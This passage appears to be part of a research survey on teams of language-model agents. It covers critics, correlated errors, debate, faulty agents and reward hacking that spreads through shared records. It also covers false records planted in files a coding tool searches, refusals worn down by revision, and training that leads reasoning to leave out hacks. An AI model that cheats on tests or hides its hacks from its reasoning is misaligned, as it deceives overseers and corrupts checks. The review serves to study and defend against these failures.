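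| Use of the critic | Success (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.0 | 50,000 |
| At every step | 62.0 | 282,000 |
| Only when the agent is unsure | 78.3 | 56,000 |

Constant criticism used five times as many tokens as selective criticism and helped less. But the agent also trained on its own successful runs during the test, so a critic that produced more successes early gave it more to learn from. With the same training and no critic, the agent succeeded on only 30.2 per cent of tasks, so training alone does not explain the gain. A different system that combined this kind of training with a critic at every step reached 74.2 per cent with 341,000 tokens. Selective criticism clearly used fewer tokens than that system, but its four-point lead in success rate could be chance because the test had only 134 tasks.

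Park and colleagues also compared small teams with a larger model. A 7-billion-parameter agent paired with a 3-billion-parameter critic succeeded on 76.9 per cent of tasks, while a single 14-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 77.2 per cent. Adding the critic therefore nearly made up for halving the agent's size. Critics helped larger agents less.

The selective system's gains are much larger than those of Vasudev and colleagues on the same household tasks. Their critic only gave a warning or another try, so the agent had to work out what to do instead. In the selective system, the critic's proposal replaces the agent's action. The systems also differ in their models and training, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from this difference in the critic's role.

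### Critics that must show evidence

A critic can also use an external check to test its objections. If it claims that a program fails on an empty list, it can run the program on one, and the system can ignore the objection if the program works. This could reduce false alarms, but it helps only with faults that the critic tests for.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related rule. A critic must support its objection with a witness, which is a specific piece of evidence that someone can check without following the whole solution, such as a counterexample to a claim, an algebraic mistake in a particular line or a failing test. The objection counts only if the witness is valid.

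In a trial of this procedure, eight models wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. Other language models judged the witnesses, and people with advanced degrees decided cases where those models disagreed. The procedure therefore still relied partly on models' opinions, and the trial did not compare critics with and without the rule.

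Marro and colleagues later used GPT-5.4 as a referee. It agreed with 88 to 96 per cent of each model's critiques, although the models' own accuracy in answering ranged from 16 to 99 per cent. Apparently, even a model that usually answers wrongly can raise sound objections if it has to point to something specific.

The critics still missed errors. When no critic had proved either of two answers to the same question wrong, the answers still contradicted each other 4.2 per cent of the time, so at least one was wrong. The rate was 14 to 18 per cent for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, the weakest model, and at most 0.4 per cent for pairs of answers by the strongest models, though this last figure doesn't count cases where both models made the same mistake.

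## Whether the agents' errors are independent

When two agents make the same mistake, their answers match and neither has a reason to recheck its work. Models can share mistakes before they exchange messages, because their developers use similar training methods and much of the same text. Discussion can then make their answers more alike, as agents adopt one another's conclusions.

### Mistakes that models share from the start

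Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair, they measured how often the two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

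Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but on Helm the increase was only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. According to the regression, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, rising to about 74 per cent if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Using two suppliers is therefore weak protection against shared mistakes, especially if both models are accurate.

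Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists three possible causes of shared errors: similar training text, features of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key. In its tests on rough numerical estimates, mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause, and models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than other models.

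Shared mistakes weaken critics as well as voting. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever both models had given it.

A panel of different models can be equivalent to surprisingly few independent voters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

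Weaker models may make different mistakes from stronger ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured models' errors in judging which of two replies was better. The average correlation between the errors of leading models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as between different Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and one with downloadable weights. Adding a weaker model can therefore make a team's errors less correlated, but it also adds that model's extra mistakes.

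### Debates between different models

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods before trying mixed teams. One was the debate devised by Du and colleagues. The others were:

- **Multi-Persona:** one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides.
- **Exchange-of-Thought:** agents with different roles share their reasoning and assess their confidence.
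- **ChatEval:** agents with different personas discuss the question and vote.
- **AgentVerse:** a verifier's assessment determines how the work continues.

The researchers ran each method with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, aiming for about six model calls per question. They used five benchmarks of general knowledge, two of mathematics and two of programming. No method clearly beat a single chain of thought in more than 20 per cent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. A majority vote over several chains usually did better still, and adding agents or rounds rarely changed the outcome.

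The debate methods did better against a direct answer, winning 34 of 45 comparisons that used GPT-4o-mini. AgentVerse scored 85.6 per cent on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 78.1 per cent for a chain of thought. But AgentVerse ran the programs it wrote, so it had an external check that the single model lacked.

Zhang and colleagues then mixed two models, picking GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random each time an agent wrote something. The table gives average scores over the nine benchmarks, in per cent.

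| Method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (Du and colleagues) | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Single chain of thought | 77.0 | about 68 | – |

For all four methods, mixing two models raised the score by 2.7 to 8.2 per cent relative to the average of the two single-model versions. For three of the four, the mixed team also beat the version that used only the better model. Most of the improvement came from questions that single-model debates got right with one model and wrong with the other.

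However, no mixed team of GPT-4o-mini and Llama had a higher average than GPT-4o-mini alone with a single chain of thought. Mixed teams did better on some individual benchmarks. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, the mixed version of Du's debate scored 70.1 per cent, compared with 66.4 for GPT-4o-mini's single chain and 67.1 for its majority vote. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the mixed debates with a simple vote between the two models, so the gains may come from combining the models rather than from the debate.

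### Repeated answers from one strong model

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether combining answers from different models works better than combining several answers from the strongest one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each reply with a reference reply, an aggregator that combined replies from six different open models won 59.1 per cent of comparisons. The same aggregator won 65.7 per cent when it combined six replies from WizardLM, the strongest of those models. WizardLM alone won 53.1 per cent.

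The single-model version is called Self-MoA, and both versions had two layers. The original paper, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), reported a score of 65.1 per cent for a three-layer mixture, so Self-MoA did about as well with fewer calls.

Self-MoA's advantage depends on knowing which model is best. Li, Lin and colleagues also tested three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. When they chose the best model for each subject in advance, Self-MoA beat the best of 13 mixtures by 2.7 points with the same aggregator, and by 3.8 points when they also chose the aggregator by subject. When they used one model for all three subjects, two of the mixtures beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

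Both the quality of the models and the variety of their answers predicted a mixture's score, but quality had the larger effect. In one test, the researchers combined 30 answers from one model. Adding a second model of similar accuracy raised the score by about 2 per cent, while adding a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5 per cent. A second model therefore seems most useful when it is about as good as the first.

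Bay and Yearick (2026) argue in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, past a certain point, sampling more answers from one model only adds to its confidence in a mistake.

Chen, Xun and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, propose a compromise called ModelSwitch, which samples one model several times and uses another only if the answers disagree. This saves calls on questions that the first model answers consistently, and because no model is shown another's answers, those answers cannot influence its own. But if the first model makes the same mistake every time, its answers will agree and the second model will not be used.

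### Right answers lost in discussion

Agents can abandon correct answers when they debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, built ten teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each team answered questions from CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K, then debated for two rounds. They compared each team's final vote with a vote on its first answers.

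Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. On average, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU and rose by 0.3 points on GSM8K. On MMLU, the accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent, while that of a team with one agent of each kind rose from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

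Overall, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Conformity would produce this pattern, but so would persuasion, since a lone agent also reads more arguments against its answer.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams of ten copies of one small model. They also ran a control in which ten copies revised their answers twice without seeing one another's, then voted. The tests were GSM-Hard and a selection of difficult MMLU subjects. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns cover only debate.

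| Test and model | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, revising alone | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
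| Hard MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in all six cases, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Qwen's recovery rate was higher than its disruption rate on both tests, so its debates might look successful to someone who had not run the control.

Conformity probably did not cause Ministral's 70 per cent disruption rate, because its agents agreed with one another less after debate than after revising alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the long prompts destabilised the model. In 100 cases, the Ministral agents reached the right answer by revising alone but not by debating. In 56 of these cases, a majority of the debating agents had started with the right answer.

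### Teams that hold back their best member

A team of agents with unequal abilities can also be less accurate than its strongest member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) built teams of four different models from a pool that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents discussed each question for four rounds without assigned roles, then voted. The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 questions from each benchmark.

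| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 83.0 | 73.0 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 61.0 |
| Team discussion | 86.0 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 63.0 |
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| Discussion, expert named | 86.0 | 83.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 75.0 |
| Ideal choice of agent | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79.0 |

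Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of the score in the last row, which assumes that someone picks the best agent for every question. But the teams were only 0.5 to 2 points behind the best single model on four benchmarks, and 10.5 points behind on MATH-500. On all five, teams did better with discussion than with a vote without discussion. The weaker members' votes thus seem to explain much of the gap, and discussion recovered part of it.

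A second experiment, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, provides stronger evidence that discussion dilutes expertise. Four agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea, and only one agent, the expert, had the official reasoning. The team's ranking error was 79 per cent higher than the expert's in the Moon task and 56 per cent higher in the sea task, and larger teams did worse.

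Compromise may explain this. In one transcript from the Moon task, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that made more such compromises tended to have larger errors on this task (r = 0.55), although the correlation does not prove that the compromises caused the errors.

Newer models may be better at rejecting bad suggestions. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), models were given a suggested answer after declining to answer medical exam questions. GPT-4o accepted 94 per cent of right suggestions and 53 per cent of wrong ones. GPT-5.2 accepted about 90 and 20 per cent respectively. The suggestions did not come from other agents, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about debate.

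### What agreement is worth after a discussion

Even if a discussion leaves the vote's accuracy unchanged, it can make agreement less informative. Take again five independent agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. They all agree on about 17 per cent of questions, and when they do, they are right 98.6 per cent of the time. Suppose they then talk, and everyone adopts the majority's answer. The vote is still right 84 per cent of the time, but the agents are now unanimous on every question, so five matching answers justify only 84 per cent confidence.

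The debates among Qwen agents in *The Cost of Consensus* show a similar effect. After debate, an average of 90 per cent of agents gave the most common answer to the hard MMLU questions, compared with 82 per cent when they revised alone, but accuracy was 6 points lower. Unanimous wrong answers also became much more common in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates.

Asking the agents how sure they are does not solve the problem. After debate, the Qwen agents reported an average confidence of 95 per cent on the hard MMLU questions, but only 60 per cent of their answers were right. Agents with right answers were only 1.4 points more confident than those with wrong ones, compared with 4.2 points after revising alone. This gap was smaller after debate for all three models on both tests.

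Agreement can be stronger evidence if the agents have checked one another's arguments, but the number of agents that finally agree does not show whether they did. A system can at least save the first answers and show the user how the agents split before they talked. Even that split overstates the evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Attempts to reduce conformity

The agents in these debates already gave their first answers without seeing one another's. This does not prevent them from conforming later, but it preserves a set of first answers that a program can count as votes.

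Another option is to let each agent read fewer replies. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried this with Qwen. On the hard MMLU questions, agents that read two replies instead of nine agreed less (82 instead of 90 per cent) and used less than half as many tokens. But accuracy was 60.7 per cent in both cases, 6 points below revising alone. Reading fewer replies did not beat revising alone on GSM-Hard either. The researchers also made the model's output more random to vary the first answers. Agreement on GSM-Hard then began 9 points lower but ended only 1 point lower, and accuracy hardly changed.

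Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents value being right over agreeing by telling them to maximise a payoff that they would receive for each correct answer. This prompt did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers that agents abandoned, and in many cases the number rose.

Simple methods that assign an agent to disagree have performed poorly. Multi-Persona, in which one agent argues for an answer and another argues against it, was the weakest of the five methods Zhang and colleagues tested. With GPT-4o-mini it averaged 67.5 per cent, compared with 71.4 for a direct answer and 77.0 for a single chain of thought. The debate with opposing roles that Li, Yu and colleagues tested on GSM-Hard also did worse than one agent. An agent that must object will attack right answers as well as wrong ones. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) examines how personas that differ in their readiness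 to agree affect a debate, and recommends designs that leave room for constructive dissent.

Weighting answers by stated confidence, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, would probably have helped little in *The Cost of Consensus*. Depending on the model, 79 to 96 per cent of the confidence ratings before debate were the maximum of 100, and the ratings had almost no correlation with accuracy.

In the benchmark tests by Pappu and colleagues, telling the team which agent was the expert raised its accuracy by 7 to 12 points on four of the five benchmarks. On all four, the team then beat the best single model. In the two survival tasks, however, teams did no better when they knew who the expert was. The researchers also used the answer key to identify the expert for each benchmark question, and a working system would not have that key. It would have to estimate each agent's reliability from its record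 on similar questions.

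## Tests with faulty members and hostile input

In most of the experiments so far, every agent tried to do its job and had accurate sources. To learn how a team behaves when something goes wrong, researchers deliberately make an agent unreliable, damage a message or plant a false document.

Adding agents creates more chances to catch a fault, but also more places where one can occur. Suppose each agent malfunctions in 20 per cent of runs, independently of the others. A single agent works properly in 80 per cent of runs. If five agents work in a chain, each relying on the one before, all five work properly in only 33 per cent of runs. If five agents each do the whole job and then vote, at least three work properly in 94 per cent of runs.

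### One faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent at a time faulty in six existing team systems, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

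| Structure | Flow of messages | Average loss (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |
| Flat | All agents talk to one another | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | One agent directs or judges others, who may also talk among themselves | 5.5 |

The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchical systems, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two kinds of fault. The structures ranked in the same order for both models and both kinds of fault.

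Without faults, the teams scored about 5 points higher than a single agent. A faulty member lowered the scores of the linear and flat systems by more than that, although the single agent in this comparison had no faults. The average loss was largest in programming, at 22.6 points, and smallest in translation, at 4.7.

The researchers then tried two defences. A challenger is an ordinary team member that is also instructed to question the messages it receives. An inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects it. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved by a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester, whose coder was faulty.

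| Fault | No defence | Challengers | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Mistakes inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the defences recovered 96 per cent of the loss from rewritten instructions and 93 per cent of the loss from inserted mistakes. They did almost no harm when there was no fault. This is much better than most critics did on ordinary work, perhaps because the coder's mistakes were ones the other agents could easily have avoided.

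These tests do not show what a faulty inspector would do, but in two other systems a faulty agent did more damage when it gave instructions than when it carried them out. One of these systems solved 22.0 per cent of the programming problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8 per cent with a faulty coder. An inspector that can rewrite every message has at least as much influence as a manager.

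Planted mistakes sometimes improved a team's results. In one case, another agent noticed an obvious planted mistake and asked the coder to correct it, and the coder also fixed an older mistake. Subtle mistakes are therefore a harder test than obvious ones.

Teams cope best with faults that are random and unrelated. In *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each agent had a fixed probability of giving a random answer in each round. On questions about legal chess moves, teams stayed much more accurate than a single agent with the same probability of failure, and adding agents and links between them helped. Random answers rarely agree with one another, so a plain vote would also filter out many of them.

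A saboteur can also have little effect. Pappu and colleagues gave one member of a team the worst possible ranking in the Moon and sea survival tasks and told it to sabotage the result. The team's ranking got only slightly worse. They suggest that the compromises that dilute an expert's advice also dilute a saboteur's.

In classical computer science, a network can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty in arbitrary ways. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of language models often tolerated a larger share of faulty members, depending on how the researchers connected them. These results are consistent with the classical limit, which covers the worst possible behaviour, because the tests covered only particular faults on tasks such as school mathematics.

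### Lost and damaged messages

A team can also fail when all its agents work properly but a message between them goes missing. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted, delayed or altered messages in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams still completed 53.0 per cent of their tasks, while sequential teams completed 3.3 per cent and hierarchical teams 3.2 per cent.

This seems to contradict the ranking by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, in which hierarchical teams did best, but the two studies used "hierarchical" for different arrangements. In the earlier study, the agent at the top could compare several versions of the same work. In the later one, the flat teams' advantage came almost entirely from the step where one agent hands its evidence to another that verifies it or decides. If that message disappeared, agents in the flat teams could often find the evidence by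 another route. When the fault occurred at earlier steps, the structures differed by less than one percentage point. A second route to the evidence seems to be what protects a team, whether it is flat or hierarchical.

Changing the structure also helped more than changing the model. On matched tasks, switching to a flat team fixed 19 to 27 per cent of the failed runs, compared with at most 4.5 per cent for switching to another language model.

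About a fifth of the fully recorded failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76 per cent when part of a message was missing, because the rest still looked normal. An agent has to notice the gap and ask for the missing part. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) found that models differ in this ability even when they perform equally well with reliable colleagues.

A single agent does not hand evidence to other agents, so it avoids this kind of fault, but it can still lose the result of a search or tool call.

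### A cheat that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, a fault that other agents might copy. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the test as faulty. Passing the test required a trick that the instructions explicitly forbade.

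Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, rather than to being in a team. The sentence said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When their instructions included it, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did.

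Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated.

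Vaid offers two explanations for why cheats spread. The first is that agents treat an accepted label as permission to cheat, which would explain why the label matters. The second is that agents can learn how to cheat from the record. Every correct solution fails the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat gives the next agent an example of code that passes. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

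The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

A single agent can also copy a cheat from its own record. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. The larger difference between a team and a single agent is how often a first cheat occurs. If each agent cheats independently 7 per cent of the time, at least one of 16 agents will cheat 69 per cent of the time, and a shared record then shows that cheat to all the others.

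The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different order among earlier models, so a model's record in one of these experiments is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. They trained small models that learned to bypass the tests, then gave those models' code to other agents as examples. With ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of its own programs and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 per cent. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed, however, it cheated while revising its code in about 25 per cent of cases.

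Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also derive a condition for a cheat to spread along a chain in which each agent reads k programs that passed the tests. If a small share x of these are cheats, an agent reads one with a probability of about kx. Let θ be the probability that it then cheats successfully, and u the probability that an agent that has read no cheats passes honestly. The share of cheats among the next programs to pass is then about kxθ/u, so cheating grows if

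kθ/u > 1.

If agents have five programs to read and a 10 per cent chance of copying, the ratio is 0.6 when they pass honestly 80 per cent of the time and 1.25 when they do so 40 per cent of the time. Honest solutions are common enough to replace cheats on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. Cheating also persisted mainly on hard tasks in the experiments, and in some chains it grew after the agent that started it had left.

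### When no agent is responsible for the whole

A team can let a harmful result through even if none of its members is faulty. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its goals included catching at least 95 per cent of cases and keeping costs low, but no program could do both. They gave the task to a single agent and to a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

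The teams usually caught fewer cases than single models did. The gap was 59 percentage points for the most capable model, Mythos Preview, about 35 for two versions of Opus, and 5 or less for two others. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a single model therefore does not predict how a team of the same model will behave, and neither does testing the team on another task. A lower score does not mean that the team was less competent, because catching fewer cases saved money.

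The researchers attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When an agent did notice, it was more likely to leave the problem to someone else or explain it away. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, averaged over the models, and how much of that improvement was associated with more testing, discovery and repair.

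| Arrangement | Additional sepsis cases caught (points) | Share explained by testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system's safety and was allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work. It hardly affected testing, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. Only the combination of the two reliably brought the sepsis teams up to the level of a single agent, and it also worked best on the news task.

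Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task either. Giving that responsibility to a single named agent was more effective.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from the transcripts. It also had information about how each program had turned out, which could have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The study also tested only Claude models. An earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found large gaps with some Claude models but no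 general gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini.

### False information from outside

Many systems have a strong, expensive model direct the work while cheaper models read the documents. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. They planted a false record among the files that the tools had to search to answer a question. A careful reader could tell that the record was false. The table shows the number of wrong answers in 180 runs.

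| Tool and false record | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker reader | Strong model with equal reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, record A | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, record B | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, record A | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong model added almost no errors, so the problem was having a weaker model do the reading. In Claude Code, the weaker model's reports on record B often left out the signs that the record was false. But the paper's title is slightly too pessimistic, because with record B the team gave far fewer wrong answers than the weaker model did alone.

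The strong model could not check the files itself in these runs because Wang and Mannby blocked its access in Claude Code and told it to delegate in Codex. In ordinary use, it might look at the originals. The team also did no worse than the strong model alone when the false record contained no clues. In Claude Code, the strong model then accepted the record in 175 of 180 runs when it worked alone and in 173 when it worked with a weaker reader.

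### Refusals

Discussion can also change whether a system refuses a harmful request. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared a single direct answer, a model that repeatedly revised its own answer, and a debate. They gave the models no special safety instructions, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the final answers were harmful.

With Qwen2.5-3B, both revision and debate produced more harmful answers than a single direct answer. A model often explained its refusal at first, then complied when it tried to improve its reply. Debate weakened refusals less than solitary revision did, because agents also switched from harmful answers to safe ones. Only the largest Qwen model tested, with 14 billion parameters, gave fewer harmful answers after debate, mainly because most of its agents refused from the start.

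Debates between models from different families had safer results. These teams usually ended up about as safe as their safest member, and a team of Qwen and Llama became safer than either model alone. A model that had given a harmful answer sometimes withdrew it after reading another model's refusal. These were small models from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

In larger teams, the final answer may not reflect an agent's refusal. Shen and colleagues had teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents write business proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. When some agents refused to take part or raised concerns, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. A single agent working alone refused more often than the teams and scored higher on ethics, but its refusals accounted for only about 22 per cent of the difference in scores. The rest remained when the researchers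 compared only the proposals that did what the client asked.

### Designs that shift the balance

Only good checks can compensate for the extra places where faults enter. Suppose each of the five agents in the chain malfunctions 20 per cent of the time, and a check after each agent repairs a share c of the faults. The chain then works properly in (1 − 0.2(1 − c))⁵ of runs. To match the 80 per cent of an unchecked single agent, the checks must repair about 78 per cent of faults. If the single agent gets the same check, the chain does worse unless the check is perfect.

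A check is much stronger when the checker can see the original evidence. Wang and Mannby had a misled worker report to five strong models, which repeated its mistake in 751 of 757 cases. When the strong models also received the source, they made no mistakes in 780 cases. In a small test with one of the coding tools, a general warning that the files might be unreliable reduced wrong answers from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40. Asking for quotations from the original worked about as well.

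Warnings work less well once the system has accepted a cheat. In Vaid's experiments, after an honest agent warned the team about a faulty test, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before the system marks any work as accepted. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues had a clean agent combine the work of several coders, and cheats almost never reached the final program if another coder had passed the tests honestly.

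Other designs monitor the agents while they work. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tests a method that uses signs of uncertainty in an agent's choices to detect when it is going wrong, then intervenes before the team acts. The method improved results in two simulated environments.

A stricter check can also reject good work. The separate verifiers that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested blocked most cheats but rejected some genuine solutions, and most of them let more cheats through when shown that the code had passed the tests. In a financial review task, *The More the Better?* (2026) found that teams of Haiku 5.5 agents caught 8.7 percentage points more of the masked defects than a majority vote over three single runs. With the stronger Sonnet 5.5, a single agent left no room for improvement on those defects, and the team raised more false alarms.

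## Whether the transcript shows what moved the answer

A current reasoning model working alone also writes out its reasoning, often at length. Advocates of teams often contrast a logged exchange between agents with a single model whose reasoning stays hidden, but the fair comparison is between one model's chain of thought and the messages of several agents. Either text can be convincing even when the answer came about in some other way.

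### What a single model's reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought gives readers something to check, but it can omit what influenced the answer, as Anthropic found in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). It can also make the model's judgement look more careful than it was. When Chun and colleagues asked Claude's Haiku 3.5 to reason step by step about whether young offenders would be rearrested, it predicted "no" every time. It was right in 71 per cent of cases because that share of the offenders were not rearrested. A reader who saw only one of these chains could not have known that the prediction never varied.

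Training can make the text less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. At the start, the model left 11.2 per cent of its reward hacks out of its reasoning, and by the end it left out 36.4 per cent. Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent rarer, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

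In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall. Training that penalises the content of agents' messages might make a team's transcript less informative in the same way, but this run did not test that.

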